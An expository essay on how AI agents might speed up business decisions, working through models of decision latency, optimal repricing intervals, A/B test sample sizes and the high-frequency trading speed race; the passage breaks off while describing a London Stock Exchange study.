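# Decision Speed in AI-Run Businesses: Competition and Oversight at Machine Pace

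## How often do firms decide, and why are people slow?

A business makes different decisions at different speeds. It may settle its budget once a year, review the price of a product every few months and answer a customer's complaint the same afternoon. For most of business history, decisions could be made only as fast as people could gather the facts, think them over, talk to colleagues and give an instruction. Computers have already removed that limit in a few activities, the best known being share trading. AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with software tools, could remove it in many others.

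A firm that relied on such agents might change prices, reorder stock or move its advertising money far more often than any group of managers could, and its rivals might do the same in response. In *AI is the Strategy*, Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) call this synthetic competition, meaning rivalry between AI-run firms that respond to one another at machine speed. The article is conceptual, and the only established company in it is an imaginary AI-run version of the airline Ryanair, so the idea remains a hypothesis. It is unclear how far competition would outpace people, what human oversight would then amount to, and whether speed would benefit firms in every market. The answers depend largely on how one defines a fast firm.

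### Deciding often and reacting quickly

Decision frequency is how often a firm makes or revises a given kind of decision. Latency is the time between an event and the firm's action in response. People often call both "speed", but a firm can decide frequently and still respond slowly to events, or the reverse.

Suppose a retailer resets the price of a coffee machine every morning, but its staff need ten days to collect rivals' prices, clean the figures and turn them into a recommendation. If a rival cuts its price on the 1st of the month, the cut does not affect the retailer's price until the 11th, even though the retailer reprices every day in between. Its decision frequency is once a day and its latency is ten days. Staff can still produce a recommendation every morning because they prepare several batches of data at the same time. Conversely, a food company may recall a product only once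 in ten years but do it within hours of a bad test result.

Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, put this difference into a formula. Their firm has to estimate the state of a market that drifts unpredictably, such as the level of demand. Every k periods it takes a sample of n observations, and it needs d periods to turn a sample into an estimate. So k is the interval between decisions (a short interval means a high frequency), while d is the processing delay, usually the largest part of latency. Each observation carries a measurement error with variance σε², and the market's movement in each period has variance σv². If the firm discards its old data whenever a new estimate arrives, its average squared error is

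σε²/n + (d + (k − 1)/2) × σv²

The term on the left shrinks as the firm collects more data. The term on the right is the cost of using old data. The expression in brackets is the average age of the data in use.

With a day as the period, the coffee-machine retailer has k = 1 and d = 10, and its data are ten days old on average. A competitor that reprices once a week but processes its data in a day has k = 7 and d = 1, and its data are four days old on average. If the two collect samples of the same size, the weekly repricer makes smaller errors. The daily repricer has to shorten d to catch up. Changing its prices more often would not be enough, since practically all of the age in its data comes from processing.

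The value of both kinds of speed depends on σv². When a market hardly moves, old data are nearly as good as new, so a firm gains little from either. Meagher and colleagues also leave out rivals, so their formula covers the value of keeping up with a drifting market but not the value of being faster than a competitor.

### Who makes the decision

Bohnsack and de Wet distinguish AI agents from the generative tools that most office workers already know. A generative tool drafts marketing copy when a marketer asks for it. An agent could pick the target customers, write to them, read the replies and adjust the campaign without a new request at each stage. In an autonomous business, AI agents make and carry out the everyday decisions, while people set the goals and handle exceptions. Bohnsack and de Wet compare it to a self-driving car, whose passenger still chooses the destination and can take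 over in an emergency. Their example is Swan AI, an Israeli startup with three founders. In March 2025, its chief executive announced a target of 30 million dollars in yearly revenue with a network of more than twenty agents and no further employees.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each of the system's decisions before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The choice affects both kinds of speed. Suppose a manager needs one minute to check a proposed price. She can approve 480 prices in an eight-hour day, so a shop that wanted to make 10,000 price changes a day would need 21 people who did nothing else. A manager on the loop doesn't delay price changes, but customers have seen a price by the time she corrects it.

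### From the annual budget to the stock exchange

The table below lists some common decisions from slow to fast. The entries are rough orders of magnitude, and individual firms vary widely.

| Decision | How often a firm typically makes it | What usually sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Once a year, with revisions in between | The financial year |
| Board decisions on strategy | Several times a year | Directors' calendars |
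| Price of one item in a shop | Every few weeks to every several months | Staff time, supplier costs, promotions |
| Fare for one flight | Up to several times a day | New bookings and rivals' fares |
| Bid for one online advertising slot | Each time a visitor opens a page, within about a tenth of a second | The visitor's arrival |
| Order to buy or sell a share | Up to thousands of times a second | New prices and trades |

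The last row refers to high-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within thousandths or millionths of a second. The trigger for a decision also changes down the table. Budgets and board votes happen on scheduled dates, while an advertising bid responds to an event and must be ready before the page finishes loading. Shop prices fall between the two. A rival's offer or a jump in supplier costs can justify a new price on any day, but the change often waits until someone has time to consider it. AI agents would probably make the most difference in this middle region, where reasons to decide already arise faster than firms make decisions.

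Firms were taking people out of routine decisions decades before current AI. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American bakery chain, did this in the 1980s. Its headquarters ran a computer system that used forecasts of customer traffic to generate instructions for each store on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, and whether to call in extra staff. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software was automatically generating replenishment orders for each store. At both companies, a computer could revise decisions whenever the sales figures changed, whereas a store manager might once have made them on a morning round.

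### Why a firm of people takes time

Part of the slowness is biological. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that deliberate reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information per second, a capacity that training barely changes. The larger part arises because a firm's knowledge is spread across many people. They have to share it through meetings, messages and reports, and each exchange takes time and risks a misunderstanding. Incentives can also distort what people pass on, as when a sales manager has reasons to shade her forecast. A single price change may need cost figures from finance, a view of rivals from sales and a director's signature, with a wait at each step until the next person is free.

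The economist Roy Radner models the handover problem mathematically in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993). He treats managers as processors of limited capacity and measures delay from when the organisation receives information to when it implements the decision. Latency is slightly longer because it includes the time news of an event takes to reach the firm. The managers' task is to combine N items into one result, for example by adding up sales forecasts from 40 shops or choosing the best of 40 investment proposals. Each manager can take in one item per step. Passing a result to a colleague takes no time, but the colleague must spend a step reading it.

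One person working alone needs 40 steps for 40 items. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe how Radner's fastest hierarchy speeds this up. With eight managers it runs as follows:

1. Each manager takes five of the 40 items and combines them. This occupies all eight for five steps and leaves eight partial results.
2. Four managers pass their results to the other four, who each spend one step adding what they receive to what they already have. Four results remain.
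3. Two of the remaining managers pass their results on in the same way, which takes a seventh step.
4. In the eighth step the last two results become one.

When the items divide evenly and the number of managers P is a power of two, the delay is therefore N/P + log₂(P), here 5 + 3 = 8. The same reasoning extends to uneven cases. After ⌊N/P⌋ steps (the division rounded down) the managers hold P partial results and have N mod P items left over, and every further step can at best halve what remains. The least delay is

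⌊N/P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + N mod P)⌉

with the logarithm rounded up. For one person and 40 items this gives 40 + 0, and for eight people 5 + 3, as before.

Eight people thus do the job five times faster than one, though they take 47 steps in total rather than 40, because seven of those steps go to reading a colleague's result. Twelve people could finish in seven steps, and hiring more would not reduce the time further. A partial result can cover at most one item after the first step, two after the second, four after the third and so on, up to 32 after the sixth, so no staff of any size can combine 40 items in six steps. Van Zandt and Radner (1996), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, state the general rule that the time needed to combine n items grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of n, however many managers are available.

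The length of a step has no such floor in the model. If a step takes a person an hour, 40 steps take a working week and eight steps take a working day. If a step takes a machine one second, the same tasks take 40 seconds and 8 seconds. A single machine working alone would then finish in 40 seconds what takes the team of eight people a working day, which makes it 720 times faster. One second is a round number chosen for comparison, not a measurement of any AI model. Reorganising a firm's managers can make this kind of decision a few times faster, while replacing them with machines could in principle make it a few thousand times faster. The case for expecting a real break with human pace rests on that difference.

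### Speed and mistakes

The faster hierarchy can also make better choices. Schulte and Grüner studied how well hierarchies pick the best proposal when managers sometimes prefer the worse of two. If each manager errs in one comparison out of ten, their formula gives one person working through 40 proposals alone about a 22 percent chance of ending up with the best one. Eight people in Radner's arrangement have about a 55 percent chance. The team does better because none of its proposals faces more than seven comparisons, while a strong proposal that the lone reviewer picks up early must survive as many as 39.

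An earlier paper, Cukrowski's *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (1995), reached the opposite conclusion. It compared ways of choosing among eight projects when managers differ in their understanding of the firm's goals. A regular hierarchy of seven people needed six steps. Radner's design needed only four people and four steps, but its expected error was about 18 percent larger. However, the calculation treats the chosen project as a weighted average of all eight candidates, when the firm actually picks only one. Schulte and Grüner's result therefore looks like the better guide, although it holds the error rate per comparison fixed. Rearranging the hierarchy cannot settle whether managers or machines make more errors when they spend less time on each comparison.

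### What delay does to a firm

The calculation so far is for a single batch of data that arrives all at once. Real firms receive new data continually, which gives delegation a drawback that was absent from Radner's original problem. A manager who spends time on a subordinate's report has less time for today's figures. Van Zandt and Radner compare her choice to one between reading the morning newspaper and listening to an assistant's summary of the past five days. When conditions change quickly enough, the newspaper is more useful. They construct a case in which it is best for one manager to compute each decision alone, even though extra managers cost nothing.

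Collecting more data can also make a firm's estimates worse, because the market changes while the firm processes the larger sample. Suppose the measurement variance σε² is 100, the firm updates its estimate every period and managers cost nothing. The delay is then Radner's minimum, which is four steps for eight observations and seven steps for 64. In a calm market with σv² = 1, the error formula gives 16.5 for the small sample and about 8.6 for the large one. In a volatile market with σv² = 10, the large sample does worse, with an error of about 71.6 against 52.5 for the small one. Meagher and colleagues find that, in general, when managers cost nothing, the best administrative staff is smaller in more volatile environments. Once managers draw salaries, small staffs are also best in very stable markets, where a few observations give a good estimate, and the largest hierarchies are best in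 moderately volatile markets.

Firms also cope with delay by letting local managers decide. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, works through a firm that must divide a resource, such as stock, among its shops. With 64 shops and one central office, every allocation uses data that are ten steps old. If the firm groups the shops into eight divisions of eight, each division can share out its own stock using data only seven steps old. But head office must then divide the stock among the divisions using figures they have already processed, which are 14 steps old. Total calculation also rises from 193 operations to 225. Divisions are often worthwhile, but they do not eliminate the delay, and Van Zandt finds that when managers cost money, the best size for the whole firm is smaller in a faster-changing environment.

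On this view, much of how companies are organized, including regional offices and limits on head office's reach, is partly an adaptation to slow information processing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to undo some of this. If one decision-maker can take in far more of the firm's situation in each cycle, there is less reason to leave choices to the person on the spot. They add that local decisions may keep their advantage in turbulent periods, when reacting quickly to local news is especially valuable, and that even a firm staffed entirely by machines cannot send signals faster than light.

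### What the calculation leaves out

Radner's steps apply to problems that a firm can break into pieces and put back together in any grouping, such as adding up forecasts or finding the cheapest supplier. Closing a factory is different, because the production director and the finance director may agree on every figure and still want different things. They bargain and try to persuade each other, and somebody has to be willing to answer for the result. Adding more processors does not shorten this kind of argument, and using faster ones may not either.

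Real companies' organisation charts don't look as they would if firms had organised themselves purely to minimise delay, which is some evidence of how much the model omits. In Radner's fastest hierarchy, even the top manager works through raw reports, and people of quite different ranks report directly to her. Cukrowski notes that Radner knew of such "skip-level reporting" at AT&T but did not think it widespread. Cukrowski's explanation is that managers exercise judgement and have goals of their own, unlike the electronic processors in the model. That explanation is plausible, even though his error calculation is shaky.

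Some of the slowness is also deliberate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that laws in finance, health and transport may continue to require human oversight, that professions such as medicine and engineering license individuals to make certain decisions, and that lawmakers have yet to write the liability rules for AI. People may also want a person to make choices with grave consequences, whatever the law requires. An autonomous business would inherit these delays wherever they apply, and they could easily exceed the time it saves elsewhere. If its agents work out a new supply contract in eight seconds, but a director who must sign it checks the queue once a day, the decision can still take a full day.

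## Why would a faster firm beat a slower one?

Bohnsack and de Wet base their case for the faster firm on three features of an autonomous business. AI agents run its core activities, people step in only for exceptions or changes of goal, and the agents learn continuously. The agents watch the market, act, and use the results to choose the next action, so nobody has to reprogram them.

The argument that a faster firm would beat a slower one rests mostly on learning. If each customer's response improves the next decision, a firm that decides more often should improve sooner, and a rival without the same data can't copy the result. Bohnsack and de Wet call this "compounding intelligence". In synthetic competition, where several such firms compete, one may detect another's price cut and respond within seconds. Bohnsack and de Wet expect this to make any market position harder to hold, and success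 to depend less on devising a strategy and more on building and training good algorithms.

A leader would keep its advantage longer if rivals couldn't copy what it learned, but lose it sooner if they could respond instantly. Both conditions could hold if firms see each other's prices but not each other's sales data. Bohnsack and de Wet don't say which effect would be larger, and their two examples can't show which. Swan AI's agents find likely customers, write to them and book meetings before a human salesperson takes over, though this description comes largely from the company. The real Ryanair, unlike the imagined one, uses software to adjust fares but has managers decide where to fly and how to respond to a price war.

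Some survey evidence links speed to profit. In 2023 Peter Weill of the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR) and the investment firm Insight Partners surveyed senior executives at 259 companies about how "real-time" their business was, meaning how far it responds immediately to opportunities and problems. MIT CISR (2024) reported that the top quarter had 62 percent higher revenue growth and 97 percent higher profit margins than the bottom quarter. However, the 97 percent is not a reliable estimate of the return on deciding faster. MIT CISR acknowledges that the executives reported their own company's financial results and rated its speed on a single measure. People at a thriving company may give it high marks for everything, and a profitable company can more easily afford fast systems. The definition also covers quick decisions by employees as well as automated ones.

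### How often should a firm decide?

A simple calculation isolates the value of speed. Suppose a shop sells a product whose most profitable price drifts at random as costs and demand change. The shop sets the best price at the moment it decides, but the expected square of the gap between the shop's price and the best price then grows in proportion to the time elapsed. For small pricing errors, the lost profit is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the expected daily loss grows roughly in proportion to the price's age. Let a be the extra loss per day for each day of the price's age. If a = $200, a price that is three days old loses an expected $600 a day.

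If the shop decides every T days, its price is T/2 days old on average, which costs aT/2 a day. Each decision also costs c, mostly in staff time, or c/T a day. The total daily cost is

aT/2 + c/T

A longer interval raises the term on the left and lowers the term on the right. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/a)

Suppose a is $200 and the staff spend $400 worth of time on each decision, collecting rivals' prices, analysing them and agreeing on a change. The best interval between decisions is two days, and the shop's total cost is $400 a day, half from outdated prices and half from making decisions. If an AI agent does the same work for 4 cents, the best interval falls to 29 minutes and the total cost to $4 a day. Each decision is 10,000 times cheaper, but the shop makes them only 100 times as often because the best interval varies with the square root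 of the cost per decision.

The table also includes a product with a much steadier market, where each extra day of age costs only $2 per day. All dollar amounts are illustrative.

| Daily loss per day of age (a) | Cost of one decision (c) | Best interval (T) | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $400 | 2 days | $400 |
| $200 | $0.04 | 29 minutes | $4 |
| $2 | $400 | 20 days | $40 |
| $2 | $0.04 | 4.8 hours | $0.40 |

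Cheap decisions save about $396 a day in the volatile market and about $40 in the steady one. But a shop can decide too often. If the shop in the volatile market ran its 4-cent agent every minute, it would spend about $58 a day, nearly all of it on the agent. Small departures from the best interval matter much less. Repricing once an hour would cost about $5 a day, compared with $4 at the best interval.

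Economists have used the same trade-off to explain why firms ignore so much news. *Inattentive Producers* (Reis, 2006) studies a producer that has to pay to acquire, absorb and process information. The producer rationally updates its information only now and then, following a plan for its price or output in between, and the paper derives the best length of time between updates. On this view, a firm that reviews its prices every few months may be responding sensibly to the expense of making decisions. If AI agents make decisions cheap, the firm should update its information more often.

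How much more often depends on what else a decision costs. *Optimal Price Setting With Observation and Menu Costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2011) separates the cost of reviewing a price from the cost of changing it, which economists call a menu cost after the expense of reprinting menus. In their model, a firm reviews its information and then chooses whether to change the price. Alvarez and colleagues point out that a firm may rarely review its prices because changing them is expensive, even if reviewing them is cheap.

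This could considerably reduce the effect of AI. Suppose $100 of the $400 the shop spends on each decision goes on new shelf labels, and every decision leads to a new price. If an agent does the rest of the work for 4 cents, a decision still costs about $100, so the best interval falls only from two days to one. The shop could review its prices more often than that and skip the smaller changes, but the labels would still limit how often it changed prices. An online shop has no labels to print, which is one reason to expect machine-speed pricing there first.

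The calculation also leaves out latency, which makes every price older, as it did for the coffee-machine retailer. A delay of L days adds aL to the daily cost, whatever the interval. If a director took a day to sign off each price, the automated shop's cost would rise from $4 to $204 a day. Removing the sign-off would save $200 a day, while making the agent cheaper or running it more often could save at most $4.

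### Being fast and being faster than rivals

Once the shop has moved from two-day to 29-minute decisions, it has little left to gain from deciding faster. Even if deciding became free and instantaneous, the shop would save at most another $4 a day. This limit comes from the shop's own market and holds whether its rivals are quick or slow.

Other situations reward only the firm that acts first. Suppose an opportunity worth $1,000 appears once a day, and the first of two firms to respond takes all of it. If they are equally fast, each wins half the time and earns $500 a day on average. One of them then pays $100 a day for a slightly faster system. It now wins every time and clears $900 a day, while its rival earns nothing. When the rival buys the same system, each firm wins half the time again, but now clears only $400 a day on average. Either could spend another $100 a day to get ahead again.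 The race can continue until the two firms have spent the whole prize on speed or one of them gives up.

In this example, a firm profits from any lead over its rival, whether the two started with a response time of one day or one thousandth of a second. Each firm therefore always has a reason to get faster. High-frequency traders have competed on speed in this way. Together, the two firms may gain nothing from the race, since there is still only $1,000 a day to win.

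If an opportunity remains after others have acted on it, a firm can benefit from speed even when its rivals are just as fast. A bakery that orders flour in line with this morning's sales wastes less, however its competitors order theirs. But when a customer asks five suppliers for a quote and signs with the first acceptable one, the suppliers are racing each other. An AI sales agent that answers inquiries within a minute would give one supplier an advantage until the other four bought similar agents. Bohnsack and de Wet accept that an autonomous model gives a firm little advantage by itself once many companies can build one.

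A rival's price cut, the paper's example of synthetic competition, usually falls somewhere in between. Suppose the shop loses $200 a day in profit for as long as a rival undercuts it. Matching the cut after half an hour costs about $4, and matching it after ten seconds costs about 2 cents. Few firms would pay much to save the difference. They would pay more if customers used software that immediately switched to the cheapest seller and then stayed there, because every second of delay could lose customers for good. So firms that could respond to each other within seconds would not necessarily race to do it.

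### Does a faster firm learn faster?

Advocates of speed often say its main benefit is learning. *Competing on the Rate of Learning*, from the Boston Consulting Group's research arm, the BCG Henderson Institute, describes companies that would learn about the market and react in seconds or even milliseconds. It contrasts them with an older type of company that learned through production. In carmaking, costs fell by about 25 percent each time cumulative production doubled, so a manufacturer learned faster than its rivals by making more cars. Bohnsack and de Wet also imagine a fast learner, an autonomous firm that tests 100 small price variations an hour.

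But learning from customers still depends on volume. Online firms find out what customers prefer mainly through A/B tests, in which some visitors see one version of a page or price and the rest see another. Chance alone will make the results differ a little, so a test needs enough visitors to tell a real difference from luck. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a standard rule for the number of visitors per version:

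n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the firm wants to detect and σ² is the variance of the outcome between visitors. The number 16 comes from the conventional choices of a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. A visitor either buys or doesn't, so σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share who buy.

Suppose 5 percent of visitors buy now, and the firm wants to know whether a new page raises this to 5.5 percent. Using the midpoint, 5.25 percent, for p gives a σ² of about 0.0497. Since δ is 0.005, each version needs about 32,000 visitors. A site with 2,000 visitors a day would need about a month to test both versions, even if an AI agent designed the page in a minute and read the results in a second.

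An agent could save time between tests. If people need three weeks to agree on what to try next, removing that delay shortens the cycle from 53 days to 32, so the site can run about 11 tests a year instead of seven. That gain is useful but far smaller than the hundredfold increase in the pricing example. Testing 100 price variations an hour would be of little use to this site because it has about 83 visitors an hour, less than one per variation.

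The size of the improvement matters even more. A change that doubled the purchase rate from 5 to 10 percent would need about 450 visitors per version, which this site would get in half a day. A change that raised the rate by 1 percent, from 5 to 5.05 percent, would need about 3 million per version and take more than eight years. Most real improvements are closer to 1 percent than to a doubling. Kohavi and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of tests at large companies, put the typical effect at under 1 percent. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search over a year and a half raised the share of visitors who booked by 6 percent in total.

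The software's speed could matter more for a very large firm. A site with 2 million visitors a day would have enough for the half-point test in about 46 minutes, so slow human decisions might then be the main delay. But an hour's visitors may not resemble a week's. Kohavi and colleagues saw purchases spike at weekends and on a November shopping holiday. Small firms can partly make up for having fewer customers by using a supplier that pools data. Bohnsack and de Wet suggest that Swan AI's agents could learn from all of its clients' campaigns together. Programs can also drop obviously bad versions early, or apply what they learn about one product to similar ones. These methods get more information from each visitor, but firms with more visitors can use them too.

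### Chasing noise

A firm that acts before it has enough data may draw false conclusions. Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that changing square shapes on a website to rounded ones raised clicks by 55 percent, based on a test with 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison at SeaWorld Orlando and on two Norwegian retail sites, with between 1.9 million and 2.9 million users in each test. The estimated increases were 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 percent, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The SeaWorld test ran for six weeks and the Norwegian tests for sixteen, even with that much traffic.

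Mistakes of this kind also occur in well-run tests, because most ideas don't work. Kohavi and colleagues cite a median success rate of 10 percent across several organisations. At that rate, 100 out of 1,000 ideas are real improvements, and tests with an 80 percent chance of detecting them find 80. Of the 900 that don't work, about 22 look like improvements by chance, so about 22 percent of the apparent successes are false. An AI agent that proposed ideas ten times as fast would produce ten times as many false successes, unless it demanded stronger evidence or proposed better ideas.

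Constant checking makes the problem worse. In *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, Miller advises firms to fix the number of visitors in advance and not to believe the testing software's figures until the experiment is over. The measured difference between two versions fluctuates as visitors arrive, so a firm that checks often enough is likely to see it cross the significance threshold by chance. A manager might check once a day, while a program could check after every visitor and adopt whichever version happened to be ahead. Statisticians have developed tests that allow continual checking, and some commercial platforms use them, but a small difference still takes many visitors to detect.

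The same difficulty affects the shop that reprices every 29 minutes. Suppose it has 2,000 visitors a day, spread evenly round the clock, and 5 percent of them buy. It makes about two sales in an average half-hour, but about 12 percent of half-hours will have none by chance. If its agent cut the price after each of these, it would make five or six cuts a day even though demand had not changed.

The formula for the best interval leaves this out because it assumes that the shop sees the best price correctly every time it decides. A larger sample would reduce the error, as in Meagher and colleagues' formula, but the shop can only get one by including sales from earlier hours or days, which are partly out of date. A firm can usually read rivals' prices and suppliers' charges exactly at any moment, so reacting quickly to them is much safer than reacting quickly to its own sales.

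### Learning only from what the firm tries

An agent can also become very good at predicting the results of its usual choices while remaining wrong about the alternatives. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, published in *Strategy Science*, presents a mathematical model of a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent may have billions of options and can plan far ahead, but it observes results only for the options its firm adopts. Eventually, each agent predicts the consequences of its own choices almost perfectly and makes the best choice given its predictions. Its beliefs about untried options may still be badly wrong, and it never gets the evidence to correct them. New business models become rare long before the agents have tried all their options.

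This is quite different from endless machine-speed rivalry, and the firms may earn high profits once the market has settled. In the model, a manager could restart the search by adding a new kind of business to the agent's options. She has less reason to do so when the existing one is profitable, as a worked case shows. Suppose her firm is worth $100 million and she is considering a search for a cheaper way of operating, under these conditions:

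- The search has a 50 percent chance of success.
- A success would disrupt the market for two years, during which the firm would earn nothing.
- After that, there is a three in four chance that the firm gains $2 million a year, and a one in four chance that fiercer competition costs it the same amount.
- Each year's money counts for 5 percent less than the previous year's.

The expected gain from the search is then about $9 million and the expected loss from the disruption about $4.9 million. The search is worthwhile if its other costs, including any retaliation by rivals, are below about $4.1 million. If the firm were worth $200 million instead, the expected loss would be about $9.8 million, and she would refuse to search even if it cost nothing.

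The mathematics guarantees that the market settles at some finite date but doesn't establish how soon, so it doesn't show that AI agents would quickly bring markets to a standstill. In the model, only people can add truly new kinds of business to an agent's options, but a firm might let its agents do this too. The more robust lesson is that a firm learns little about choices it has never made from rapid feedback on its current ones.

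### When it pays to wait

A shop can reverse a bad price within minutes, but it can't easily undo a merger or the construction of a warehouse. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory of irreversible investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone such an investment has a valuable option to wait and learn more, and it gives up that option when it invests.

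Suppose a retailer can build a warehouse for $10 million beside the site of a proposed housing estate. In a year it will know whether the estate is going ahead. The warehouse will be worth $16 million if it is and $6 million if it isn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building today gives an expected profit of $1 million. Waiting a year and building only if the estate is going ahead gives a half chance of making $6 million, for an expected profit of $3 million, leaving aside interest and the earnings lost in the first year. If the retailer could resell the warehouse for what it cost, it would have no such reason to wait.

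Competition weakens the case for waiting. If a rival might take the only suitable plot during the year, the retailer has to multiply the $3 million by the chance that the plot will still be free. With these numbers, waiting is still better unless the retailer thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to build first. A race for a scarce site can therefore justify an early decision, though the retailer needs more than a vague fear of falling behind.

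The missing fact is the housing developer's decision, so an AI agent that finished the investment analysis in ten seconds instead of ten weeks would not change the answer. The faster analysis would help if the uncertainty came from the retailer's own unfinished research. The agent could also prepare the plans during the year and order the work within an hour of the announcement, so the retailer could deliberately decide late and still act very quickly.

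Even some advocates of machine speed recommend keeping slow decisions separate from fast ones. The BCG Henderson Institute borrows from the biologist Lawrence Slobodkin, who described how species respond to change with quick, reversible adaptations, such as new behaviour, before making deeper, more permanent ones. The institute suggests that firms adjust to a newly popular product at machine speed but keep people working on trends that unfold over years. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* similarly recommends that AI agents frequently update forecasts and choose among existing business models, while managers meet less often to consider adding new ones. Managers would meet sooner if forecasting errors persisted or a sudden shock hit the market.

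## What happened when machines took over trading?

Trading in shares and futures has moved closer to machine speed than almost any other business, and it did so long enough ago that economists have measured many of the effects. Automation made trading cheaper for investors, but most of that gain seems to have come early. Firms have since kept competing to be a few millionths of a second faster than each other, and investors bear much of the cost.

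### From the trading floor to the data centre

Until the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial trades. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), traders known as specialists announced the best buying and selling prices for their stocks by hand. In Chicago, traders in crowded pits shouted and signalled to each other to trade futures, which are standard contracts whose value follows the price of something else, such as eggs or a share index. *Be grateful for drizzle* (MacKenzie, 2014) describes how fiercely the pit traders of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange resisted electronic trading. Leo Melamed, its leading advocate, often received death threats. The exchange launched its first fully electronic product in 1997, and by 2004 the resistance had collapsed.

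In New York, the rules had protected slow trading. If the NYSE displayed the best price for a stock, other markets generally could not trade at a worse one, even when someone on the NYSE's floor had to handle the order by hand. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ended this protection for manual prices. The NYSE began to offer fully automated access to its prices at about the same time. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1 to 25.1 percent.

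The NYSE became 14 times faster and still lost about two-thirds of its market share. The rule change also let other markets compete on more equal terms, so this doesn't prove that customers left in search of speed. But becoming much faster than it had been did not protect the exchange from rivals.

Programs now do most of the work that floor traders once did. When a pension fund wants 100,000 Apple shares, its bank's software may split the order into as many as a thousand small ones to avoid pushing up the price. High-frequency trading programs trade for their owners' profit, and MacKenzie describes two ways they make money. A market-making program continually offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. Other programs accept such offers when they calculate that the price is about to move by more than the spread.

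### A race for one stale price

Latency arbitrage is profit from trading on a price that another trader has not yet had time to update. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace it to the design of modern exchanges. The following example shows how it works, with invented figures:

1. A market maker in a New Jersey data centre offers to sell 1,000 shares of a fund at $100.01 each and to buy 1,000 at $99.99. The fund tracks the 500 leading American stocks and is currently worth $100.00 a share.
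2. In Chicago, the price of a futures contract on the same 500 stocks jumps. Every firm with a fast link to Chicago can now tell that the fund is worth $100.10, so the offer to sell at $100.01 is out of date, or stale.
3. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer. At the same moment, four rival firms send orders to accept it. All five have seen the same news and have equally good equipment.
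4. The exchange's computer processes the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation comes first, nothing happens. If a rival's order comes first, the rival gets the shares for 9 cents less than they are worth and gains $90 at the market maker's expense. The other firms are too late.

The market maker has four opponents, so it loses four races out of five on average, even though it is as fast as any of them. None of the firms has secret information or has misjudged the value of the fund. The profit exists because the exchange accepts messages at any instant and handles them one by one, so some firm always comes first, however small its lead. Budish and colleagues propose replacing this system with an auction about every tenth of a second.

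The market maker has to recover its losses from ordinary investors through the spread. Let h be half the spread, which is what an investor pays per share on each trade. Suppose that investors trade with the market maker V times a day, that the fund's value jumps K times a day, and that each jump is J cents. To keep the sums simple, every trade is for 1,000 shares. The market maker could always give up its role and chase stale prices instead, so in the long run both activities have to be equally profitable. With N equally fast firms, the market maker earns Vh from investors and loses (N − 1)/N of the stale-price profits, which are K(J − h) in total. Each rival collects 1/N of them. The two earn the same when

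V × h = K × (J − h)

With 90 investor trades and ten 10-cent jumps a day, h is 1 cent, as in the example. Investors pay $900 a day. The market maker loses $720 of this in eight races and keeps $180. Each of the four rivals wins two races and also makes $180.

This formula doesn't include the number of firms or the speed of their equipment. Investors pay $900 a day whether all five firms react in a second or in a microsecond (a millionth of a second). But any lead is still profitable, as it was in the race for a $1,000 daily opportunity. If one of the four rivals gets a microsecond ahead of everyone else, it can win all ten races and earn $900 instead of $180. Each of the five firms could spend up to $180 a day on speed before it would do better to leave. If they all spent that much, investors' entire $900 would go to equipment.

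In the earlier example, the two firms wasted only their own winnings. Here, the winnings come from people who aren't in the race and would be served just as well if all the firms were slower.

### What the speed costs

News from Chicago matters so much because changes in the value of American shares tend to show up first in futures, which trade in a data centre in the suburb of Aurora. The shares trade in data centres in New Jersey, roughly 1,200 kilometres away. Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so even a perfectly straight cable would take about 6 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to carry the news. Microwaves sent between towers take about 4. A firm with only a cable would therefore get the news 2 milliseconds after rivals using microwaves, and would lose practically every race that starts in Chicago.

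When MacKenzie was writing in 2014, firms had rented all the space on the towers closest to the shortest route. One company had begun to use both lasers and radio, since fog blocks lasers and rain interferes with some radio links. In the data centres, a cabinet for 30 to 40 computers cost $1,500 to $15,000 a month, and a large firm could spend well over $1 million a year on space in one centre. The Chicago exchange coiled the cables of the computers nearest to its own so that every customer's cable was the same length. Staff moved between firms often enough that the main ways of spotting an opportunity were common knowledge. Because firms had similar information and methods, they had few ways to beat each other apart from speed.

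It was hard to measure how much the races cost investors because exchanges' ordinary records show completed trades and cancellations but not failed attempts, so a race looked like a single trade. To find the failed attempts, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the full set of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained under its legal powers. Their data cover 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large British companies. A clock at the edge of the exchange's network recorded when each message arrived.

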